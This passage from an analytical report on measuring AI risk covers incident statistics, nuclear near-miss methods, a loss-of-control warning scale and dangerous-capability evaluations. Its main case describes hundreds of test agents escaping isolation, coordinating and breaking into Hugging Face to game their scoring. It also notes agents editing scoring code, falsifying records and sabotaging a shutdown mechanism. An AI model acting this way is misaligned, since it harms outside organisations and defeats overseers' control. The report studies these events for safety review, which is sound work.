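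Exposure was harder, since nobody counts how many deepfakes people make. The team used the popularity of eight free deepfake programs on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and mark projects they like with a star. It added up the stars and let each one lose half its weight every 24 months, to allow for tools going out of date. For media attention it used the volume of Google searches for "deepfake". It then fitted this model:

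log(expected incidents) = a + b × time + c × time² + d × attention + log(exposure)

The last term makes expected incidents double when exposure doubles. The team measured excess risk as the logarithm of the ratio of actual to expected incidents, so a positive value meant more incidents than the model predicted.

The raw count stayed near zero until 2023 and then surged. The adjusted series shifted upwards in March 2022, almost a year earlier, and stayed higher on average for the next 43 months. If the adjustment is sound, it revealed an early warning that the raw count did not show. The early shift still appeared after several changes to the method, although its date moved to as early as September 2021 in one version.

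These results have three limitations. The model contains a time trend, so the excess measures departures from that trend and can't show how dangerous deepfakes are per use. The estimated effect of attention was large, with 88% more incidents for a typical rise in searches, but it was not statistically significant. GitHub stars measure which code programmers like, so they don't count a scammer who pays for a commercial voice-cloning service.

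The adjusted measure depends heavily on this proxy, as the last months of the series show. From February to September 2025 deepfake incidents were more frequent than ever, yet the adjusted measure fell almost to its long-run average because the exposure index had grown so much. Either deepfake tools had become less harmful per use or stars had grown faster than use, and Abraham and colleagues do not settle which. Their labels are also unstable, since one version of their phase system classes the period after March 2022 as "unmitigated" and another as "mitigated".

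### Incidents per unit of AI use

Road safety researchers have long used deaths per mile driven to tell whether deaths fell because driving became safer or because people drove less. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to build an equivalent measure for the most advanced AI systems. The lead author works for a company that insures AI and has a commercial interest in the answer, but the paper describes its methods and their weaknesses in detail.

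They combined four series into an incident index: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and enforcement figures from OpenAI and from Anthropic, such as banned accounts. A second index combined measures of use, including the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, the amount of text that models process, and business spending. With 2023 set to 1, the incident index reached 3.77 in 2025 and the usage index 19.26. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%:

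3.77 / 19.26 ≈ 0.20

Removing any one series left the 2025 ratio between 0.11 and 0.31, so the fall does not depend on a single source. But all the versions could share the same error. The incident index counts both harms that happened and harms that companies may have prevented, for example by banning an account, so a company that hires more moderators will appear to have more incidents. The paper also suggests that under-reporting is growing as AI failures become routine and less newsworthy, which would make the ratio fall without any gain in safety. Three yearly figures are too few to formally establish a trend.

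Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many American conversations about suicide or self-harm get a bad response from a chatbot. They began with OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and applied that share to the estimated number of users of all chatbots. This gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then applied OpenAI's figures for how often its models gave an undesired response, and estimated 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. By these estimates, bad responses rose by two-thirds while the rate per conversation fell from 60% to about 33%.

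Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by OpenAI's failure rate, so dividing harm by exposure gives that failure rate again. The improvement is therefore OpenAI's finding about its own models, extended to every other company's. When the team allowed for rough uncertainty in their inputs, they estimated a 59% chance that harm per conversation was falling while exposure grew.

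### What quiet years show

For catastrophes, the count may be zero. People sometimes cite this as evidence of safety, and we can work out how strong that evidence is.

Suppose catastrophes happen independently at a constant average rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a quiet record, we look for the λ at which that chance is only 5%:

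e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

Under the statistical rule of three, if there have been no events in n years, we can say with 95% confidence that the yearly rate is below about 3/n. After 100 years without an event, the bound is 0.03 a year, or about one event every 33 years.

Powerful general-purpose AI has been in wide use for only a few years. Three years without a catastrophe give an upper bound of one catastrophe a year, and at that rate the chance of at least one in the next year would be 63%. The actual rate may be far lower, but three years without a catastrophe are not enough on their own to rule out a rate that high. Lowering the bound to 2% a year, the rate assumed in the worked example on warnings and false alarms, would take 150 years without a catastrophe.

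The calculation so far assumes that each year offers the same opportunity for catastrophe. But if use grows fourfold a year, slightly less than the growth in Trout and colleagues' usage index, the early years contribute very little evidence. The table sets first-year exposure to 1 and holds risk per unit of exposure constant.

| | Constant exposure | Exposure growing fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
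| Exposure in year 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exposure in year 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Exposure in year 3 | 1 | 16 |
| Total quiet exposure | 3 | 21 |
| Highest plausible rate per unit | 3 / 3 = 1 | 3 / 21 ≈ 0.14 |
| Exposure in year 4 | 1 | 64 |
| Bound for year 4 | 1 event | about 9 events |

The same three years without a catastrophe are now consistent with up to nine in the fourth. A longer record barely lowers this bound. While exposure grows fourfold each year, the coming year always contains about three times as much exposure as all earlier years combined, so the bound is still about nine after ten years without a catastrophe.

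The risk of catastrophe per use may not be constant. If it fell as fast as the ratio that Trout and colleagues calculated, the bound for the fourth year would be about three events instead of nine. But their ratio describes common incidents, such as those that lead to lawsuits and banned accounts. Better training could make these rarer while greater capability makes a catastrophe more likely. Total use may also be the wrong measure of exposure. If only models released in the past year could help someone make a biological weapon, only one of the three years without a catastrophe is evidence about that path to catastrophe, and the bound for it is three events a year even if exposure stays constant.

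Quiet years are some evidence about the level of risk. If the yearly chance of catastrophe were 50%, the chance of three quiet years would be 12.5%. If it were 2%, the chance would be 94%. Three quiet years are therefore about 7.5 times as likely at the lower figure, which should count heavily against predictions of immediate disaster. But if the yearly chance were 0.2%, the chance of three quiet years would be 99%, only slightly higher than at 2%. The record therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the yearly risk is 2% or 0.2%, even though the difference matters for policy.

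The count of zero catastrophes also depends on the filters described earlier. Everyone would notice a single disaster that killed thousands of people, but if the same number died one at a time in different hospitals or homes, it might take years for anyone to connect the deaths to AI.

### Heavy-tailed losses

Estimating the chance of a very large harm from the many small ones on record works for some quantities, but it is unreliable when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, extreme losses account for much of the total damage.

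The simplest heavy-tailed model is a power law, in which the chance that a loss exceeds some size x is

P(loss > x) = (m / x)^α

where m is the smallest loss counted and α, the tail exponent, determines how quickly large losses become rare. Take 1,000 incidents a year that each cost at least $1 million, with an α of 1. On average about 100 will cost more than $10 million, 10 more than $100 million and one more than $1 billion. The 900 incidents between $1 million and $10 million cause about $2.3 billion of damage in total, and so do the 9 incidents between $100 million and $1 billion. The same applies to every tenfold range above that, including ranges in which nothing has happened yet. In most years the average recorded loss is therefore too low, since the year did not include one of the very rare events that raise the average.

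Estimates for catastrophes are also highly sensitive to α. In this example, a loss above $200 billion would happen about once every 17 years if α is 0.8, every 200 years if α is 1, and every 2,300 years if α is 1.2. If analysts knew the cost of 50 incidents, their estimate of α would have a standard error of about 0.14, so they could not distinguish between these three values. They would also have to assume that catastrophes follow the same pattern as ordinary incidents. Data on chatbot errors may be of little use for estimating the risk from an engineered pathogen, just as BP's data on falls and cuts was of little use for estimating the risk of explosions.

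Nobody has established that losses from AI follow a power law, but there are reasons to expect very unequal losses. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so a single defect could affect a large part of the economy at once. They also think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, from a refund policy that a chatbot invented in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. A fall in the ratio of incidents to use wouldn't reveal either problem, and Trout and colleagues acknowledge that this ratio doesn't describe how losses are distributed.

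### Could survivors have observed an extinction?

Human extinction presents an additional difficulty because nobody would be left to record it. Anyone who looks back will find a history without extinction, whether the risk was high or low. Some philosophers conclude that such a history is no evidence of safety, because the likelihood ratio is 1. A weaker form of the argument applies to disasters that usually lead to extinction. Survivors will find fewer of these in their past than the true risk would suggest, because most histories that contain one have no survivors.

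Critics reply that the argument overlooks survival itself as evidence. If 1,000 worlds each had a 50% yearly chance of extinction and another 1,000 each had a 2% chance, about 125 of the first group and 941 of the second would still have people in them after three years. All the surviving worlds would have the same clean record, but 88% of them would be low-risk, so a survivor would have good reason to think the risk is low. Similarly, a prisoner who survives fifty marksmen firing at him should suspect that they meant to miss, even though he couldn't have observed his own death. Defenders answer that we aren't a random draw from a collection of worlds, and that we should take our own existence as given before weighing any other evidence.

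For AI, the critics have the better case. People alive today were also alive before the quiet years began, and they could have predicted then how likely they were to survive under each level of risk. They can therefore treat their survival as ordinary evidence about the risk. The original argument is more persuasive for events in the distant past, such as asteroid impacts before humans evolved, when nobody existed to make a prediction.

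The dispute makes little practical difference to an AI review. Most catastrophes, as defined here, would kill thousands or millions of people but leave billions alive to record the event, so the problem does not arise. Even if the critics are right, the years without extinction provide only the modest evidence calculated above.

### What counts are good for

Incident counts are most useful when harms are frequent and visible, reporting rules stay the same and someone measures exposure. California's collision file meets these conditions, and its counts reflected the Cruise suspension within three months. A reviewer could test leading indicators against such a file, for instance by checking whether a company's results in simulated driving tests predict its collisions per mile. News-based databases are not reliable enough for this. A reviewer who publishes totals from them anyway should also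 state the inclusion rules, any change in those rules and the best available measure of exposure.

News-based databases can still provide a minimum count of a harm. If editors have confirmed three separate cases, at least three have occurred. One well-documented case can also show that a harm people had treated as hypothetical is possible, even though the sample is biased.

The individual reports often contain more information than the total. Abraham and colleagues read the database's entries on self-driving cars, without using the state's data, and identified three turning points in California: Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, the arrival of Cruise's cars in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. They present this as evidence that experts can succeed where an automatic count fails. The test is weak because they already knew the industry's history, and they concede that they identified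 changes in deployment, not in risk. But knowing when and where deployment changed is useful to someone without mileage data.

For severe harms, a reviewer should look at the largest loss each year as well as the number of incidents, because a heavy-tailed risk can grow while the count stays flat. The reviewer should also record how each serious incident ended, because two incidents may differ greatly in how close they came to something much worse.

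## Near misses and precursor events

Reviewers can learn about a catastrophe that has never happened by studying smaller events, but only if both lie on the same causal path. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply. They closed off the leak after about twenty minutes, and the core survived because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power. Eighteen months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, in a similar reactor running at nearly full power. The operators there made the same mistake and took more than two hours to close off the leak, and about half the core melted.

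The Davis-Besse event was a precursor to the Three Mile Island meltdown because it included most of the steps that led to the meltdown. A worker's broken leg at Davis-Besse would have been more harmful than the stuck valve, but it would not have been a warning of the meltdown.

### Heinrich's accident triangle

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every accident with a major injury there are 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety managers draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many concluded that a company can prevent major injuries by reducing the number of small accidents.

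Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio, because his original files are lost. Later editions of his book applied it only to similar accidents that happen to the same person. The idea is reasonable with that restriction. Whether a dropped hammer misses a worker, bruises him or kills him is largely luck, so counting dropped hammers helps estimate how many deaths they will cause.

Without the restriction, the triangle can mislead. At a plant with 300 falls and 30 gas leaks a year, halving the falls cuts total accidents by 45% but does nothing to prevent an explosion like the one at Texas City.

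Research on the triangle has had mixed results. Saloniemi and Oksanen found in 1998 that Finland's construction industry tended to have more deaths in years with fewer accidents. But Yorio and Moore studied more than 25,000 American mining sites and found in 2018 that sites with more minor injuries were more likely to have a death later. Both findings are compatible with the causal-path rule. Minor injuries at a mine share causes with deaths, since falling rock can bruise or kill, but the same may not hold across a whole construction industry.

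### How the nuclear regulator measures a near miss

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run its Accident Sequence Precursor programme since 1979, the year of Three Mile Island. Its analysts estimate how close an event came to damaging a reactor's core. They use a risk model of the plant, which lists the combinations of failures that would lead to core damage and gives each failure a probability. They then work through four steps:

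1. Establish what happened, including which equipment failed or was out of service.
2. Set the probability of each of those failures to 1 in the model.
3. Leave everything that worked, or that nobody needed, at its usual probability of failure.
4. Add up the probabilities of all the sequences that could still have ended in core damage.

The total is the conditional core damage probability. The third step is essential because a generator that started during the event might have failed. If analysts treated everything that worked as certain to work, they would assign every near miss a probability of zero.

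Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power while one of its two backup generators is broken. The core will be damaged only if the other generator fails (5%), a steam-driven pump fails (2%) and staff do not restore power in time (10%). With the two failures that have already happened set to 1, the probability is

1 × 1 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. These figures are invented, and a real model would add up many such sequences.

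Sometimes staff find broken equipment before anyone has needed it. The analysts then calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted:

increase = (yearly rate with the fault − usual yearly rate) × years the fault lasted

If a broken pump raises the rate from 2 to 14 in 100,000 a year and goes unnoticed for a month, the added risk over that month is one in 100,000.

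The NRC calls an event or fault a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. The storm would count as a precursor, but not a significant one. For events that shut a reactor down, the one-in-a-million cut-off is raised at plants where a standard loss of normal cooling gives a result above that level.

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that acid had eaten a cavity through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that the cavity had raised the probability of core damage by about six in 1,000, which made the event a significant precursor. Because the lining held, a count of injuries would not have revealed the problem.

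These estimates rest on decades of data about valves, pumps and generators at about a hundred broadly similar reactors, so analysts can check most of the inputs against experience. Core damage is too rare to test the final probabilities directly, and a model that leaves out an accident sequence will underestimate the risk.

### What failed and what held at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark on which AI agents try to exploit a particular weakness to break into software. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards and meant to keep the agents offline and isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents nevertheless exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company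 that hosts AI models and data. Two of the investigators work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI would score their test. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages were among those 198. The attack did not improve the agents' scores, because OpenAI's scoring program did not work as they assumed.

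The table applies the NRC's first step to this event, using the two accounts and a report by the broadcaster KQED that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion on its own.

| Barrier | What happened |
|---|---|
| Isolation of the agents | It failed. Agents reached one another, the internet and another company's systems. |
| The agents' own restraint | It mostly failed. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on their message board during the attack quickly joined in, although a few refused. |
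| OpenAI's monitoring | It was largely missing. OpenAI had not applied its monitors of agents' reasoning to these tests, and a security alert came only on 19 July. |
| Hugging Face's defences | They failed to keep the agents out, but staff then detected and ended the intrusion. |
| OpenAI's ability to stop the agents | It held. Staff began shutting down the tests on 19 July. |

An analyst would treat the first three barriers and Hugging Face's defences against entry as having failed. Hugging Face's detection and OpenAI's shutdown worked, but the analyst would still assign each its usual chance of failure. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests. During those four days the response depended on Hugging Face, and another victim might have noticed later or not at all.

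OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. In a test it built after the incident, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when the test used the instructions and controls of OpenAI's public product. Both results suggest that the missing safeguards mattered, but both come from OpenAI itself. The company also improved its monitoring using what it learned from the investigation, so the monitors might do worse against behaviour that nobody has seen before.

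The breach had precursors of its own. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, heavy agent activity caused an outage. The security team opened an incident, fixed a known weakness and rebuilt the affected service. The people leading that response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, and the tests resumed. Agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, about six weeks after the first internal sighting.

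Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signals that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI agrees that some should have prompted an earlier response. The agents in May and July did the same two forbidden things, communicating with one another and reaching the internet, so the earlier events were precursors to the breach, although hindsight makes such signals look clearer than they were. The outage shows how a precursor can go unrecorded, since staff who treat an event as an ordinary technical fault have no reason to log it as an AI near miss.

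### What a catastrophe would have required

The July event could have led to catastrophe by at least two paths, each requiring different further steps. For a catastrophic cyberattack, agents or the people directing them would have had to reach systems whose failure can kill thousands, such as a power grid, and damage those systems instead of looking for information about a test. Defenders would also have had to fail to repair the damage in time.

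Loss of control would have required the agents to keep operating after OpenAI tried to stop them. To do that, they would probably have needed copies of the model and computing power that OpenAI could not switch off. They would then have had to avoid or withstand everyone else's attempts to shut them down, and cause harm on a very large scale.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, reviewed the incident in a brief. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) quotes the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, who named three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal (one the developers did not intend), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Bengio said all three had occurred together in a real system. The panel concluded that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can reliably control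 more capable agents. It did not predict severe loss of control, nor did it treat the uncertainty as evidence of safety.

The panel's three conditions help identify a precursor, but they do not show how close the event came to catastrophe. The agents were capable of pursuing the goal of cheating on a test, but a catastrophe would have required them to pursue a more destructive goal against defenders trying to stop them. The panel's stronger point is that if agents can understand safeguards and plan around them, a safeguard that held in July may not hold against a more capable model.

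### Why no defensible number follows

To calculate a probability like the NRC's, an analyst would need a reasonably complete list of the sequences from the July event to catastrophe, and a failure probability for each remaining barrier. Nobody has either. Suppose three barriers remained, and the most an analyst could say was that each had between a 1% and a 50% chance of failing. If the barriers failed independently, the chance of catastrophe would be between

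0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

and

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

The event's severity could be anywhere from the NRC's minimum for a precursor to 125 times its minimum for a significant precursor.

The barriers may not fail independently either. If three barriers each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in 1,000 when the failures are unrelated, but one in 10 when they all result from the same weakness. Nuclear analysts also have to allow for shared causes of failure, such as floods. Shared weaknesses are a serious concern here because the agents, unlike floods, searched for ways around obstacles and told one another what they found.

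The independent investigation could not supply the missing inputs because Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to leave out how effective the safeguards were, how far the security compromise extended, and whether agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists active safeguards and the agents' willingness to go further among the topics METR wants a full investigation to cover. Such an investigation could narrow the ranges, but one event would still provide little data on how often each barrier fails.

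In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. This is a personal judgement about how many barriers remain, which the investigation did not measure. Before July, an analyst could have given a low probability to hundreds of supposedly isolated agents cooperating to attack an outside company. The attack is firmer evidence that this probability must now be higher, at least for persistent agents with impossible tasks and few safeguards.

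### Other breaches and the 2025 espionage campaign

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, adds that those two companies' AI systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems. It also cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI to agents that hijacked a German website in May. Since three developers had incidents, a mistake peculiar to one company is a less likely cause. But the incidents are not fully independent evidence, because the developers may train and test their agents in similar ways.

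In an earlier case of deliberate misuse, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions. The attackers succeeded in a few cases before Anthropic closed their accounts. Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work, which limited how far the attackers could rely on it.

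People directed the espionage campaign with hostile intent, which was absent from the July breach. The safeguards on a public product failed to stop the attackers at first, but Anthropic's monitoring eventually caught them. Together, the two incidents would count as a near-catastrophe only if a hostile group could obtain and run agents like the 700 that cooperated in July. The July attack mainly involved an unreleased model with reduced safeguards, which outsiders could not use. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, which would make it easier for hostile groups to obtain and run such agents.

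### Warning levels for loss of control

A reviewer could grade an event against written criteria even if nobody can calculate how close it came to catastrophe. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose a scale for this in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The scale adapts a method that intelligence agencies developed to warn of military attacks. They define an indicator as a behaviour to watch for and an indication as evidence that the behaviour has occurred. The scale was published in February 2026, so the July breach tests it on an event that could not have influenced its wording.

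They name seven indicators. The last column of the table compares each with the accounts by OpenAI and by Wijk and colleagues.

| Indicator | Meaning | July breach |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing to comply | Partly: agents planned to make cheating look legitimate |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight, including by working with other AI systems to gain access | Yes: agents coordinated to gain access |
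| Deception | Creating false beliefs in people | Unclear: agents falsified some records, but to fool a scoring program |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | No clear evidence |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining tools, permissions or network access beyond set limits | Yes |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing an objective that only appeared to match the intended one in training | Probably: agents pursued a passing score instead of the intended solution |
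| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing alignment over cycles of deployment | Unclear: unauthorised communication increased, but during training |

The scale then has six levels:

| Level | Criteria, in shortened form |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications in research, testing or production |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
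| 3 | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system; and/or signs that become more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4 | Widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; and/or systems that can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
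| 5 | Control fundamentally compromised, correction ineffective and harm at scale; and/or a system that has pursued misaligned objectives autonomously, with cascading effects across connected systems or critical infrastructure |

The July breach fits Level 4 best. The agents operated far outside their intended limits and undermined the controls meant to isolate them, which meets the second of that level's two criteria. Because "and/or" joins the criteria, meeting the second alone appears to be enough.

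The scale has no rule for tests that affect outside systems, so a developer could instead argue for Level 1 because the agents were taking part in an internal evaluation. That argument is weak because the agents attacked a real company's live systems. The first criterion for Level 4 lists four conditions separated by semicolons, without specifying whether an event must meet all of them or just one. The breach caused measurable harm and probably showed three indicators, but one internal test hardly counts as "widespread production incidents".

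The breach clearly falls short of Level 5 under the short version of the scale in the paper's summary, which lists only failed control, ineffective correction and harm at scale for that level. OpenAI stopped the agents, and the harm was limited. Someone could still argue for Level 5 because the agents pursued misaligned goals autonomously and their actions affected connected systems at more than one company. But putting the breach in the same class as an uncontrollable disaster would make the top level much less useful.

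It is also unclear whether the levels describe individual events or the state of the world. Together, the breaches at several developers might meet the Level 3 criterion of a consistent pattern across deployments, even if each alone would be Level 2. There is no rule for lowering the level after an incident ends or developers fix the cause. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level.

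The broad indicators could also produce false alarms. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count insecure AI-written code as goal misgeneralisation, and cite research that found security weaknesses in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-generated files. If each such file counts as a production incident, these incidents were already widespread before July, though most had little to do with loss of control. They also cite experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. That behaviour is much more closely related to loss of control. Counting indications would give the two findings equal weight unless reviewers also recorded which barrier each one affects.

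A reviewer could make the scale more reliable by settling the "and/or" question, adding a rule for internal tests and having several people grade the same events independently. The 2025 espionage campaign would be a good test case because it was a serious cyberattack but may score low on a scale for loss of control, since people directed it.

### What the law counts as reportable

The NRC can analyse precursors because nuclear plants must report many equipment failures even when nobody is harmed. AI developers have weaker reporting duties. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of that office said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The breakouts at Anthropic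 and Meta did not trigger the law either.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that California, New York and Illinois define these incidents identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. To fall into the remaining category, an event must meet all of these conditions:

- The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
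- It does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
- The manner in which it does so demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena thought the breach might meet the deception condition, but in July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. Wijk and colleagues later found falsified records in at least 96 transcripts. This strengthens the case for deception, although the alterations were small tests and the agents were trying to fool a scoring program. The evaluation exception probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking inside a controlled environment, not an attack on another company.

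The risk condition is the hardest to meet. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks under the law as those that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the breach fell far short of both thresholds. An official would have to decide whether it still showed that such an outcome had become more likely. Arnold and Llerena point out that that decision may require the information a report should provide.

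The state's record is therefore mostly a lagging indicator, and even the category that does not require harm excludes near misses whose significance is still uncertain. The reports do not mention the July breach, one of the most informative AI near misses of 2026. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Limiting paperwork this way is reasonable, but it makes an absence of reports weak evidence of safety.

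Developers face somewhat different duties in the European Union. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach. But EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons between developers. The brief recommends mandatory reports of near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use, and independent investigations of the serious ones. It also proposes trialling legal protection for developers who report early and candidly.

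*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that New York's RAISE Act encourages some organisations to avoid reporting, and that there are no standards to make reports of AI incidents reliable. It also notes that developers quickly found previously undisclosed incidents after the OpenAI breach became public. Some of the apparent surge in the summer of 2026 may therefore come from developers searching old records. A reviewer can reduce this error by plotting near misses by the date they happened, and listing separately when staff noticed them and when the public found out.

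OpenAI now wants California to strengthen SB 53. If the state adds near misses to the incidents that must be reported, reviewers could apply both the old and new definitions for a few years to see how much of any increase in reports comes from the change in the law.

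## Results of dangerous-capability evaluations

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a dangerous-capability evaluation. Developers and governments run such tests to get a warning before anyone is hurt, so the results are meant to be leading indicators. How much warning they give depends on how closely the test resembles the harmful act and how hard the testers tried to get the model to perform. The evaluation gap is the difference between a model's test results and its effects in real use, which the tests can overstate or understate.

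### Four kinds of test

The cheapest evaluation design is a set of written questions with known answers. An agent task gives the model software tools and a job to finish. In a cyber range, which is a simulated network, an agent attacks practice computers in several stages. The most expensive design is a controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI.

| Design | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
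|---|---|---|
| Question set | The model can solve written problems in the field | Whether a person could act on the answers |
| Agent task | The model can finish a piece of work on a computer | Whether it can join many such pieces into a whole project |
| Simulated network | The model can carry an attack through several stages | Whether it would beat defenders who notice and respond |
| Controlled trial | People do better with the model than without it | Whether other people would gain more, or newer models would help more |

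*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing code for laboratory robots, designing DNA fragments that would join up correctly, and getting a DNA order past the screening that suppliers use to catch dangerous requests. Every agent tested beat the median expert on all three tasks. The screening result is closer to harm than a knowledge score because a real attacker would have to get past such screening. But all three tasks take place on a computer, and somebody would still have to do the laboratory work.

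### Showing a capability and ruling it out

A measured score is normally a lower bound on what a model can do. One genuine success shows that the model can do a task, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may not have elicited the model's full ability. Elicitation includes writing good instructions, supplying the right tools, allowing enough computing time and, where possible, removing the model's trained refusals. METR (2026) points out that attackers can spend months on this, while developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

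Running too few attempts has the same effect. Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task 2% of the time. A tester who runs it 20 times has a 67% chance of seeing no success at all:

0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

An attacker who runs it 100 times has an 87% chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

Agent tests can also go wrong for ordinary reasons. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected examples from logs, the step-by-step records of what agents did. In some benchmarks, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. In another benchmark, a scoring bug made one model's result 16% too low. On a benchmark in which agents handle airline customers' requests, mistakes and ambiguities in the tasks understated the best agents' consistent success by nearly 50%.

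Scores can also overstate capability. Agents have found answers in blogs, copied a bug fix from a software project's history and changed the scoring code to report success. A pass is reliable as a lower bound on capability only if someone has checked how the agent got it.

In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because, as Bengio and colleagues report, testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That result is compatible with models that would help a great deal or barely at all. A reviewer should record that the companies can no longer use the tests to argue that the models are safe, which is a good reason for precautions but not a measurement of danger.

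### Virology on paper

Written tests were a major reason for those precautions. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, developed by SecureBio, an American non-profit that studies biological risks. Test-takers must work out what went wrong in a laboratory experiment and how to fix it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while the latest models, working on their own, scored 55–61%. METR reports that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in the experts' own specialities, which should have favoured the experts.

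When models scored below experts on dangerous-capability evaluations, developers could cite the results to argue that their models added little danger. That argument no longer works for most biology benchmarks, where models now do at least as well as experts. But a model that outscores an expert on a written test may still be unable to help a beginner complete an experiment.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested whether people can use a model's knowledge. They gave novices AI models and eight groups of biology problems that could be solved on a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that these novices were 4.16 times more accurate than others who had only the internet.

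On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices with AI scored 28%, which is above the experts' average but only about half of what the latest models score alone. The novices seem to have failed to use much of the models' knowledge, although some of the difference may arise because the latest models are better than those the novices used. This gap supports Vaccaro and colleagues' recommendation that every uplift study also measure how the AI performs without a person.

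### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices with physical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 76 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet but no AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

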